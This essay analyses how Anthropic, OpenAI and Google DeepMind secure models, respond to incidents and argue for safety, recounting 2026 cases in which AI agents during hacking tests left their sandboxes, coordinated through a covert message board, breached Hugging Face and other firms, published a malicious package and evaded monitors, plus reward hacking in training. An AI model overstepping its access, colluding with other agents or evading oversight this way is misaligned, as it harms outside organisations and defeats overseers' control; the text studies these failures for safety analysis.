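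Anthropic's own plan falls well short of its recommendations for the industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover states that specifically target the company. For automated AI research, it plans "moonshot" research projects to find new ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach a particular level of security.

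That gap is now real, because Anthropic has passed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, according to its November share filing. Anthropic recommends that a developer in this position have security roughly in line with SL4. In February, it wrote that defending against nation-states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved", though it may have made progress since then.

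### What OpenAI promises at High and Critical

When a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard, even during development. For self-improvement, these controls are the only safeguard its table of capabilities requires at that level.

At the Critical capability level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, this is the strictest rule at any of the three labs. However, the rule does not define how strong that standard must be, and AI Lab Watch noted after the framework's release that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

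Astra was the first real test of this rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated testing, restricted network access, and stronger encryption and protection for the weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements, but did not halt all development. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after putting new requirements in place, and four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

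Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If the controls it introduced in August were the Critical standard, work that met them could continue. But OpenAI has described those controls only in general terms, in posts, and does not appear to have added a Critical security standard to its framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra's weights are safe from a criminal group, a state agency or neither. The missing standard matters more now that OpenAI has released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber.

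### Does security depend on what other labs do?

Google says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole frontier AI industry adopts them. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, each of which would cost $10 million to steal. If one lab raises the cost of stealing its model to $100 million, a thief can still steal the other for $10 million. The first lab's extra security may have slowed its research, but the world is not much safer.

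Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause to build protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Cooperation could also reduce how much security each lab needs. Anthropic would base the required level on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside it would not have to treat one another as threats.

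The argument depends on stolen models being interchangeable, and they often are not. If one lab is clearly ahead, a thief cannot get the same capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic's policy accounts for this by committing the company to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. States may also want several models, in which case preventing each theft still helps.

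The argument hardly applies to containment, because a lab that improves its containment removes one source of danger whatever its competitors do. If OpenAI's model escaped and attacked a hospital, the harm would be the same even if another lab's model could also have escaped. Neither Google nor Anthropic draws this distinction clearly, although Google counts the same security measures as protection against self-exfiltration.

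Google may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level at least matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities. If every lab did the same, they could all stay at the current level and cite each other as justification. Google may also accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

Anthropic commits to more if its competitors are careful. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay development if necessary. Such evidence is hard to get because labs keep many details of their security secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions applies. A single careless or secretive competitor could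 therefore release Anthropic from this commitment.

Conditional promises are weaker, as the objection says, but unconditional ones are useful only if labs keep them. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 because it feared having to stop while others continued, although it said this had not yet happened. The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

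Anthropic wants outside bodies to eventually decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. Labs would then no longer have to judge one another's security from the outside. In the meantime, labs can do more alone than the argument implies. OpenAI paused training and Anthropic postponed it in 2026 without waiting for competitors to do the same. But these delays lasted weeks or a few months, and reaching SL4 could take much longer.

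## Incident response and the failures of 2026

Incident response begins once another layer has failed. It has six steps: detect the problem, stop the activity, patch the weakness, investigate what happened, notify the people affected and revise the safeguards. The order can vary, since a lab may have to stop a model before it knows what the model has done. But a mistake at one step can undermine the others. For example, a lab that patches a weakness before it understands the problem may close one route and leave another open.

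In 2026, models from all three labs broke into other organisations' systems during tests. These cases are better evidence about incident response than any list of measures.

### What the labs name

Anthropic's bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response deal mostly with jailbreaks. A bounty hunter gives Anthropic a working example of a jailbreak, which makes it easier to fix. Someone who wants to misuse the model may keep or sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it, so Anthropic also needs threat intelligence.

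A repair that takes days may be fast enough to stop someone who needs months of advice to build a weapon, but not to stop an agent that is breaking into a server.

OpenAI's equivalents are threat disruption, which includes banning abusive accounts, and a rapid-response programme that investigates new jailbreaks around the clock. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common system for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

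OpenAI has a separate rule for a model's own actions. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule's best feature is that doubt leads to a pause. Its main weakness is that an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the concern is detected.

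Google DeepMind's framework includes patching jailbreaks, monitoring models after release and, as part of SL2+, a 24-hour capacity to respond to security incidents. SL2+ is a standard for protecting model weights, so this capacity may not cover a model that attacks another company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a single model, has separate sections on action against abusive accounts and on controlling the model.

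### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests to measure those abilities fully, and had also switched off its classifiers. The agents ran without the instructions and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the test. The main remaining layers were the sandbox, the network restrictions, ordinary security monitoring and whatever restraint the models had learned in training.

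The agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They also used this service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
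- On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, the agents were back on the internet through a flaw the repair had not fixed.

OpenAI had therefore detected parts of the problem three times before the attack. It then failed more seriously in passing on the information and deciding what to do with it. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they repaired a damaged service without realising that agents were cooperating to get around its limits. OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack if it had stopped the tests until someone had worked out why the agents were doing this. Axios' *OpenAI saw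 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert because agents were attacking its internal systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

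Stopping the agents also took time. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Pausing the tests within an hour would have prevented both. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but found another version still running six days later.

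Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to independently examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack itself but not the warnings in May and June, the decision on 27 June or the response after 19 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of most of the human errors.

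### Claude models in misconfigured tests

Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler mistake, a misunderstanding with Irregular, the AI testing company it had hired to run hacking exercises. As a result, Claude had internet access, although its instructions stated that it did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models ran with their usual safety training but without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse. Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

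Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. It started its review on 23 July, halted all cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by the time it published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

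Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry. The registry's own security systems removed it after only about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

The first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed an incident. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and Claude found the same four incidents again but no others as serious. This is useful evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it would find incidents that leave fainter traces, because Anthropic's first two methods had already found these four.

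Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems were part of a simulation. In September, after replaying the records, it concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

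The difference affects what needs to be fixed. If the only problem is an open connection, closing it is enough. If the model is also willing to attack real systems, it may do so again wherever it has been given a connection for legitimate reasons. In a separate case that Anthropic acknowledged, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

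METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR can read records from outside the incident period and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This is a much broader remit than it had at OpenAI. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of late November.

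### Gemini and the delay in disclosure

Irregular had also left internet access open in a May test of Google's Gemini. The model's fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini entered the systems of three companies (News, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*, 2026). TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* describes this as an escape, but because the connection was open, Gemini had little containment to break through. Google declined to name the version of Gemini involved, and its public statements don't specify which safeguards were running.

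Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised that a system was real. According to RMF24's Polish report *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, Google does not classify the incidents as misalignment, because Gemini had believed it was still in the test.

Anthropic's investigation gives two reasons to be cautious about this. Anthropic first relied on the same kind of explanation but later withdrew it. One of its research models also stopped after recognising that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the incident from various points, the model usually continued the attack. Gemini may have better judgement, and three stops are better evidence than one, but without similar replays it is hard to tell how reliably Gemini would stop.

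Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July. Google informed the three companies and the US federal authorities, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the only labs without a disclosed security lapse.

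| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off or absent | Classifiers, product instructions, action review, chain-of-thought monitoring; weaker refusals | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Unclear |
| What failed | Containment, alignment and response to earlier warnings | Network settings, alignment and review of test records | Network settings; Google disputes that alignment failed |
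| Who discovered it | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI then identified its agents | Anthropic | Irregular |
| Time from first access to discovery | 12 days from renewed internet access until OpenAI made the link | About three months; about seven for the fourth incident | Two to three months |
| Time from discovery to public disclosure | One day | Six days; up to about five weeks for the fourth | About seven weeks |

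Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incidents because the model had caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look for flaws and sets the rules in advance, and these three companies had invited nobody. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, criticised Google for the delay and for being too quick to dismiss the possibility of a more serious problem.

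Google's decision is defensible if the only purpose of disclosure is to protect victims, since Google made sure that they knew and Irregular had fixed its systems. But disclosure also leads other companies to check their own systems. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify the attacker. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Irregular found the Gemini incidents when it re-examined its tests after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had said nothing, the Claude and Gemini cases might still be unknown.

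The Straits Times says that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in September. The following week, OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, together with six examples of misalignment that it had not disclosed before.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have prevented the attack?

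OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was using in its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It bases this on retrospective testing, in which it applied safeguards to records of the incident or recreated similar conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report give three main results:

- OpenAI's cyber classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in the hacking test as unsafe.
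- In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce attempts to compromise out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold.
- In every record that OpenAI tested, automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The classifier result is probably the strongest evidence for OpenAI's claim, but it is also the least surprising, because the agents were told to hack and OpenAI's classifiers block hacking. With the classifiers on, the agents could hardly have started their exercises, let alone attacked another company to find the answers. OpenAI had switched the classifiers off so that the test would measure the model's abilities instead of the classifiers.

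Even a hundredfold reduction can leave some attacks if a test involves many runs. If, hypothetically, 500 of 1,000 runs would normally attack systems outside the test, five still would after the reduction. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared access and discoveries, so even one successful run could have helped many others.

The review of old records has a different limitation, because the records show what an agent did when nothing blocked it, not how it would have reacted to a block. It might have stopped, or it might have looked for another way, as these agents did after the repair in early July. The review can also err in the other direction, because a block at the beginning might have alerted staff before the agents had learned to cooperate. Rerunning the whole test with the safeguards on would be more informative, if OpenAI could do so safely.

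OpenAI also says that its chain-of-thought monitors, as of late August, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had already improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should be expected to catch this attack. It is harder to know how well they would catch a different one.

Anthropic's retrospective tests had mixed results. It found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic first reported. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the model act without constant approval, would have blocked two of them. Anthropic's new offline monitors for sabotage and recklessness missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion, that the environment was simulated. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore repeat the model's mistakes.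 Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch such behaviour.

OpenAI's claim is plausible for its customers, whose agents ran with the production safeguards. But those safeguards were off during the test, so they could not protect Hugging Face. Testing can also be more dangerous than ordinary use, because the labs give their newest models difficult hacking exercises and run them many times. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises in OpenAI's test, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed within the rules had a strong incentive to look for solutions outside them.

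A lab can measure a model's abilities without turning off every safety layer. It has good reason to remove refusals and classifiers that block hacking, because they would lower the score. But a monitor that intervenes only when an agent leaves the test would not affect an honest solution, so OpenAI could have kept its chain-of-thought monitors running without spoiling the result. It says it did not do so because it had concentrated them on internal use and frontier training, which it considered riskier.

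### Pauses and repairs

Immediately after discovering its role, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which types of work could resume. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest training run for longer.

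Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since Astra's hacking abilities had also made them necessary. It is therefore unclear how long OpenAI would have paused for the incident alone.

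Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and paused those run by outside partners for longer. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of the training environments were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic had made substantial repairs before it knew of the incidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

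Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For these it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. Other labs had the same weakness. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and Google's case brought the number of labs to four. OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Safety layers at different labs may seem independent but depend on the same supplier.

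Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to check this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, and tell the model what it must not do instead of just describing the environment. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open and the statement "you do not have internet access" is therefore false. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

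Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the company's testing. It does not appear to have announced a pause or changes of its own on the scale of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now monitor their own tests as they run. Anthropic's new classifier blocks suspicious actions automatically, whereas OpenAI's rule leaves the decision to people, who may take up to an hour in total. An hour would have been quick enough for the Hugging Face attack if the monitors really had given more than a day's warning, but it might have been too slow for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which was online for only about an hour. OpenAI plans to add automatic shutdown for severe cases. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely.

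OpenAI's procedural changes may matter as much as its technical ones. The company is setting out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It is also building a tool to find and halt all tests of a particular kind. Clear rules would have helped on 27 June, when responders knew about the message board but let the test continue.

OpenAI now also rewards models in training for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, which should reduce the pressure that impossible exercises create. It is teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so when another agent told it to.

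Failures have continued since these repairs. OpenAI had already tightened its network controls when the model reached the internet during training in September.

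## Which layers each lab's safety argument depends on

The removal test consists of deleting a layer from a lab's safety argument and checking whether the conclusion still follows. An unplanned version of this test occurred when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off several safety layers, and the remaining ones did not stop the agents. Doing the test on paper can also show that an argument depends on something other than a layer, such as an assumption about attackers or a limit on the model's abilities.

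### Anthropic's argument on misuse

In its ASL-3 report of May 2025, Anthropic argues that its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are good enough. The main argument has five steps:

1. A person without expert training needs dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon.
2. To get them from a guarded model, that person needs a universal jailbreak that does not make the answers much worse.
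3. The classifiers make such jailbreaks very hard to find.
4. If someone does publish one, Anthropic will probably learn of it.
5. Anthropic can usually fix the weakness quickly.

Anthropic concludes that attackers will rarely have a good public jailbreak, but it does not claim to have blocked every path to harm. It sees no reliable way to put a number on the risk, so it interprets its standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths.

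Without the classifiers, the argument fails at step 3. Anthropic points out that public jailbreaks can get around the refusals of most models without such classifiers. Refusal training is less important to this argument, because without it the classifiers would still check requests and answers.

Step 4 relies on the bug bounty, threat intelligence, offline monitoring and red-teaming. Anthropic could lose any one of these and still learn of most public jailbreaks, but if it lost all four, a jailbreak could work for months. Step 5 is also essential, because knowing about a jailbreak is of little use without a way to stop it. In one Anthropic test, retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

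Step 1 is an assumption about attackers rather than a layer, and the argument is weaker if a single good answer is enough.

The report also considers six other ways an attacker might get lasting help:

| Route | What Anthropic's argument depends on |
|---|---|
| A public universal jailbreak | Classifiers, discovery and quick repair |
| A jailbreak the attacker finds alone | Classifiers, and other people finding the same jailbreak soon |
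| A jailbreak bought on the black market | Classifiers, and the difficulty of keeping a jailbreak secret while selling it |
| A trusted customer's exemption | Vetting, monitoring of exempt customers and the search for leaked keys |
| Stolen weights, for the thief's own use | Weight security |
| Stolen weights, made available to others | Weight security, and Anthropic noticing the copy and shutting it down |
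| Harmless-looking questions | Classifiers |

The classifiers matter for only four of the seven routes. Anthropic needs vetting only because it grants exemptions, and ending them would close that route. The weakest safeguard in the table is probably shutting down a stolen model, because Anthropic might stop a public website that offers it but not every private copy.

For eleven months, the classifiers were missing on the platforms where contractors talked to Anthropic's models. Anthropic had written in the ASL-3 report that if its output classifiers failed and harmful questions got answers, it would consider this worse than an available universal jailbreak. But when it discovered the gap, it raised its estimate of the earlier risk by only one step. Its conclusion about this limited group therefore depends less on classifiers than the 2025 argument suggests. The same may not be true of the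 general public, which is much larger.

Anthropic's argument about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons did not at first depend on any safety layer. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team create such a weapon, and it listed only continued testing of the models' capabilities as a current measure. It rated the risk as low with substantial uncertainty, which was higher than its rating for known weapons at the time. The existing classifiers might have blocked some requests for help with new weapons, but the argument did not rely on them.

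### Anthropic's argument on misalignment

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) drew reassurance from the model's general capabilities, its goals and tendencies, and the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour. These gave Anthropic strong reassurance about plans that required long, reliable work without detection, but weaker reassurance about harm from a single action.

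Anthropic's February 2026 report makes four claims about Opus 4.6. First, Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with persistent dangerous goals. Second, the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals. Third, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Fourth, the model is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while security and monitoring are in place. Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient without the others.

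The first claim is supported partly by the wide use of earlier, similar models without serious warning signs. This evidence is weaker when a new model is much more capable than the last, so in April Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also wrote that limits on the model's access (containment) were not enough on their own to rule out any of the dangerous pathways, because the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved.

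The April report has two pillars, the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. If these were 1% and 10%, to take invented figures, the overall risk would be 0.1%. But tests of the model's covert capabilities, such as keeping secrets, are evidence for both pillars, so if the tests underestimate the model, both figures may be too low. If the true values were 5% and 50%, the risk would be 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

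In August, Anthropic divided naturally arising misalignment into three kinds, including pervasive misalignment, which appears across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm Anthropic would fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
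|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with harm (claim 4) | Low, together with probability (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

Monitoring contributes mainly in the last column. Without it, claims 2 to 4 still seem to keep the risk low. But they also depend on monitoring, because Anthropic infers that dangerous goals are rare partly from having watched its models at work and found no sign of them. Anthropic's argument therefore relies on monitoring both to help stop harm and to provide evidence that there is little harm to stop.

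Without the alignment evidence, the argument fails more obviously. Anthropic would have no good reason to rate pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, and it claims only to be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm.

Both parts depend on claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could reliably hide its intentions could pass the alignment assessment and evade the monitors. Anthropic's argument thus depends most on a limit to its models' abilities, and that limit may disappear as the models improve.

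thezvi thinks claim 1 is probably true for now, but rejects claims 6 and 7. Claim 6 is about pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. If it exists, detection has already failed, so he sees little reason to expect Anthropic to prevent the harm. This is a strong objection, although Anthropic relies mainly on such misalignment being rare. Claim 7 is that eight listed pathways to catastrophe cover the danger well enough. thezvi replies that having an answer to eight expected dangers is poor evidence about an unexpected one, because the defenders had those eight in mind when they prepared. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice widespread misbehaviour, since it had overlooked the open internet access in its hacking tests until OpenAI's incident prompted a review.

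### OpenAI's argument on misuse

*Path to Astra* contains no numbered argument, but OpenAI explains enough to reconstruct one. The argument starts from the premise that Astra is dangerous. In a test based on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of a browser that runs a website's code, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's argument therefore cannot rely on limited ability, which is part of Anthropic's case on new weapons.

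OpenAI also argues that Astra refuses most harmful cyber requests, that classifiers block many of those it would answer, that offline detection finds abusers, and that only selected testers get the most advanced functions. It concludes that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

The safety argument depends on restricted access, because its conclusion would no longer follow if everybody got the version with fewer refusals. It probably depends on the classifiers too, since a persistent attacker would eventually get past Astra's refusals. Whether it depends on offline detection is harder to judge. Offline detection may be essential against someone who spreads an attack over many conversations, but the other layers might stop most single requests.

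It is also unclear whether the argument would hold without refusal training, because *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate for the model but no failure rate for all the layers together. If the classifiers stopped almost everything by themselves, OpenAI could reach the same conclusion without the refusals.

### OpenAI's argument on misalignment

OpenAI ranks its layers more explicitly. In its safety overview for Astra, it calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

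OpenAI again starts from the premise that Astra can do severe damage, this time without a malicious user. It then argues that Astra rarely tries to exceed its authority and that monitoring can quickly stop it when it does. Isolation also limits what the model can reach during training, but after release its reach depends largely on the access users give it.

OpenAI's safety argument depends on both alignment and monitoring. Without alignment, the monitors would have to deal with a model that often tries to exceed its authority, and the argument would fail because OpenAI accepts that monitors could not replace good alignment. Removing monitoring would also make the argument fail by OpenAI's own standard, because OpenAI writes that its safeguards for a model with such abilities "must be able to rapidly detect and contain" seriously harmful actions. OpenAI calls alignment primary because it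 wants alignment to prevent most of the harm, but it still needs monitoring.

The two layers may also fail together, because Astra could evade the monitors in some adversarial tests. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks this evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Monitoring is likely to work well against an overeager agent that writes down what it is doing, but it would be a worse backup if alignment training had produced a model that tries to avoid detection.

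### Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk

Google DeepMind's 2025 technical paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. The second is to limit the harm from a misaligned model through safeguards around it, such as monitoring and access controls.

The Frontier Safety Framework is more flexible. At the lower of its two kinds of capability level, Google can accept the misalignment risk of a deployment if safeguards reduce it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google needs only one of these findings, so its safety argument does not depend on either in particular. At the higher levels, which cover models that accelerate or automate AI research, Google has to judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Evidence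 about the model's tendencies still counts, but it is not enough on its own.

Under the framework, Google considers the history of related events, so how it classifies an incident could affect its later decisions. Google does not regard Gemini's intrusions into three companies as misalignment. It may therefore give those intrusions less weight when it next assesses how likely its models are to act against their instructions.

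For misuse, Google treats a model that has reached none of the listed capability levels as acceptable without any particular safeguard, so the safety argument depends entirely on whether the capability tests are right. Once a model has reached a level, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It also considers the models other companies have already released. If these are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

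This marginal-risk clause is partly reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it makes Google's argument depend on the weakness of a competitor's safeguards, which can change. Suppose 100 attackers already get help from another company's model. Releasing an equally unguarded Gemini might help only five more, so its marginal risk looks small. If the other company then fixes its safeguards, the 100 attackers can switch to Gemini, and the risk from Gemini increases about twentyfold without any change by Google.

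Google can update its assessment after release, which would help if it noticed the change quickly. The clause is also only one of several considerations, and Google does not list it among those for deployment safeguards against misalignment. The omission is sensible, because a lab's safeguards against misalignment reduce risk whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic also assesses marginal risk in its Risk Reports, but it assesses absolute risk too, meaning the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, the absolute figure would show the danger from the start.

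### What a full safety case would add

Google requires a safety case at its higher capability levels, and Anthropic recommends safety cases for the industry. Safety cases come from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that researchers adapting safety cases to AI mostly try to show that a finished model is safe to deploy, without sufficiently considering how its developers designed and trained it. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it did not crash when tested.

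Feakins and colleagues also object that some published examples go straight from evidence to a claim without explaining the connection. This makes the removal test harder to apply. A refusal rate and a monitoring result may both support the claim that a model is safe, but unless the developer explains how, nobody can tell whether the claim would still hold without one of them.

Anthropic partly answers the first objection, because its Risk Reports cover training as well as the finished model. In its account of Astra, OpenAI mentions changes to training but relies mainly on tests of the finished model. Google's framework specifies little about what a safety case should contain.

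### Whether the labs act on their arguments

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay within its scope well enough. This is good evidence that OpenAI treats alignment as a layer its safety argument depends on. It already had a monitor for Astra models that could stop unauthorised actions, and it could have released GPT-6.1 with that monitor if it had believed that monitoring could make up for weaker alignment. However, OpenAI may have had other reasons to skip a version, and it is hard to judge how strict its alignment standard is without knowing how badly GPT-6.1 did.

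OpenAI's handling of its long-running model in July shows less about individual layers. OpenAI added a monitor before it restored limited access, but it also built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and gave users more control, so it is unclear which of these changes it considered essential.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. In February it rated misalignment risk as "very low but not negligible", and in April as very low but higher than before. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card first gave the risk as low, but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

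Anthropic raised the rating without rejecting any of the eight claims. According to thezvi, it thought the claims supported a rating of very low for the kinds of misalignment it had analysed, but chose low because it had become less certain. He agrees with the higher rating and points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low in claim 8, so the total could not have been very low.

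Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating even though its formal argument did not require this. But an unspecified increase in uncertainty doesn't identify which layer had become less reliable. Anthropic's September investigation was more helpful because it concluded that the alignment audits had failed to warn of such severe misalignment. This conclusion directly weakens the alignment evidence that claims 3 and 4 depend on.

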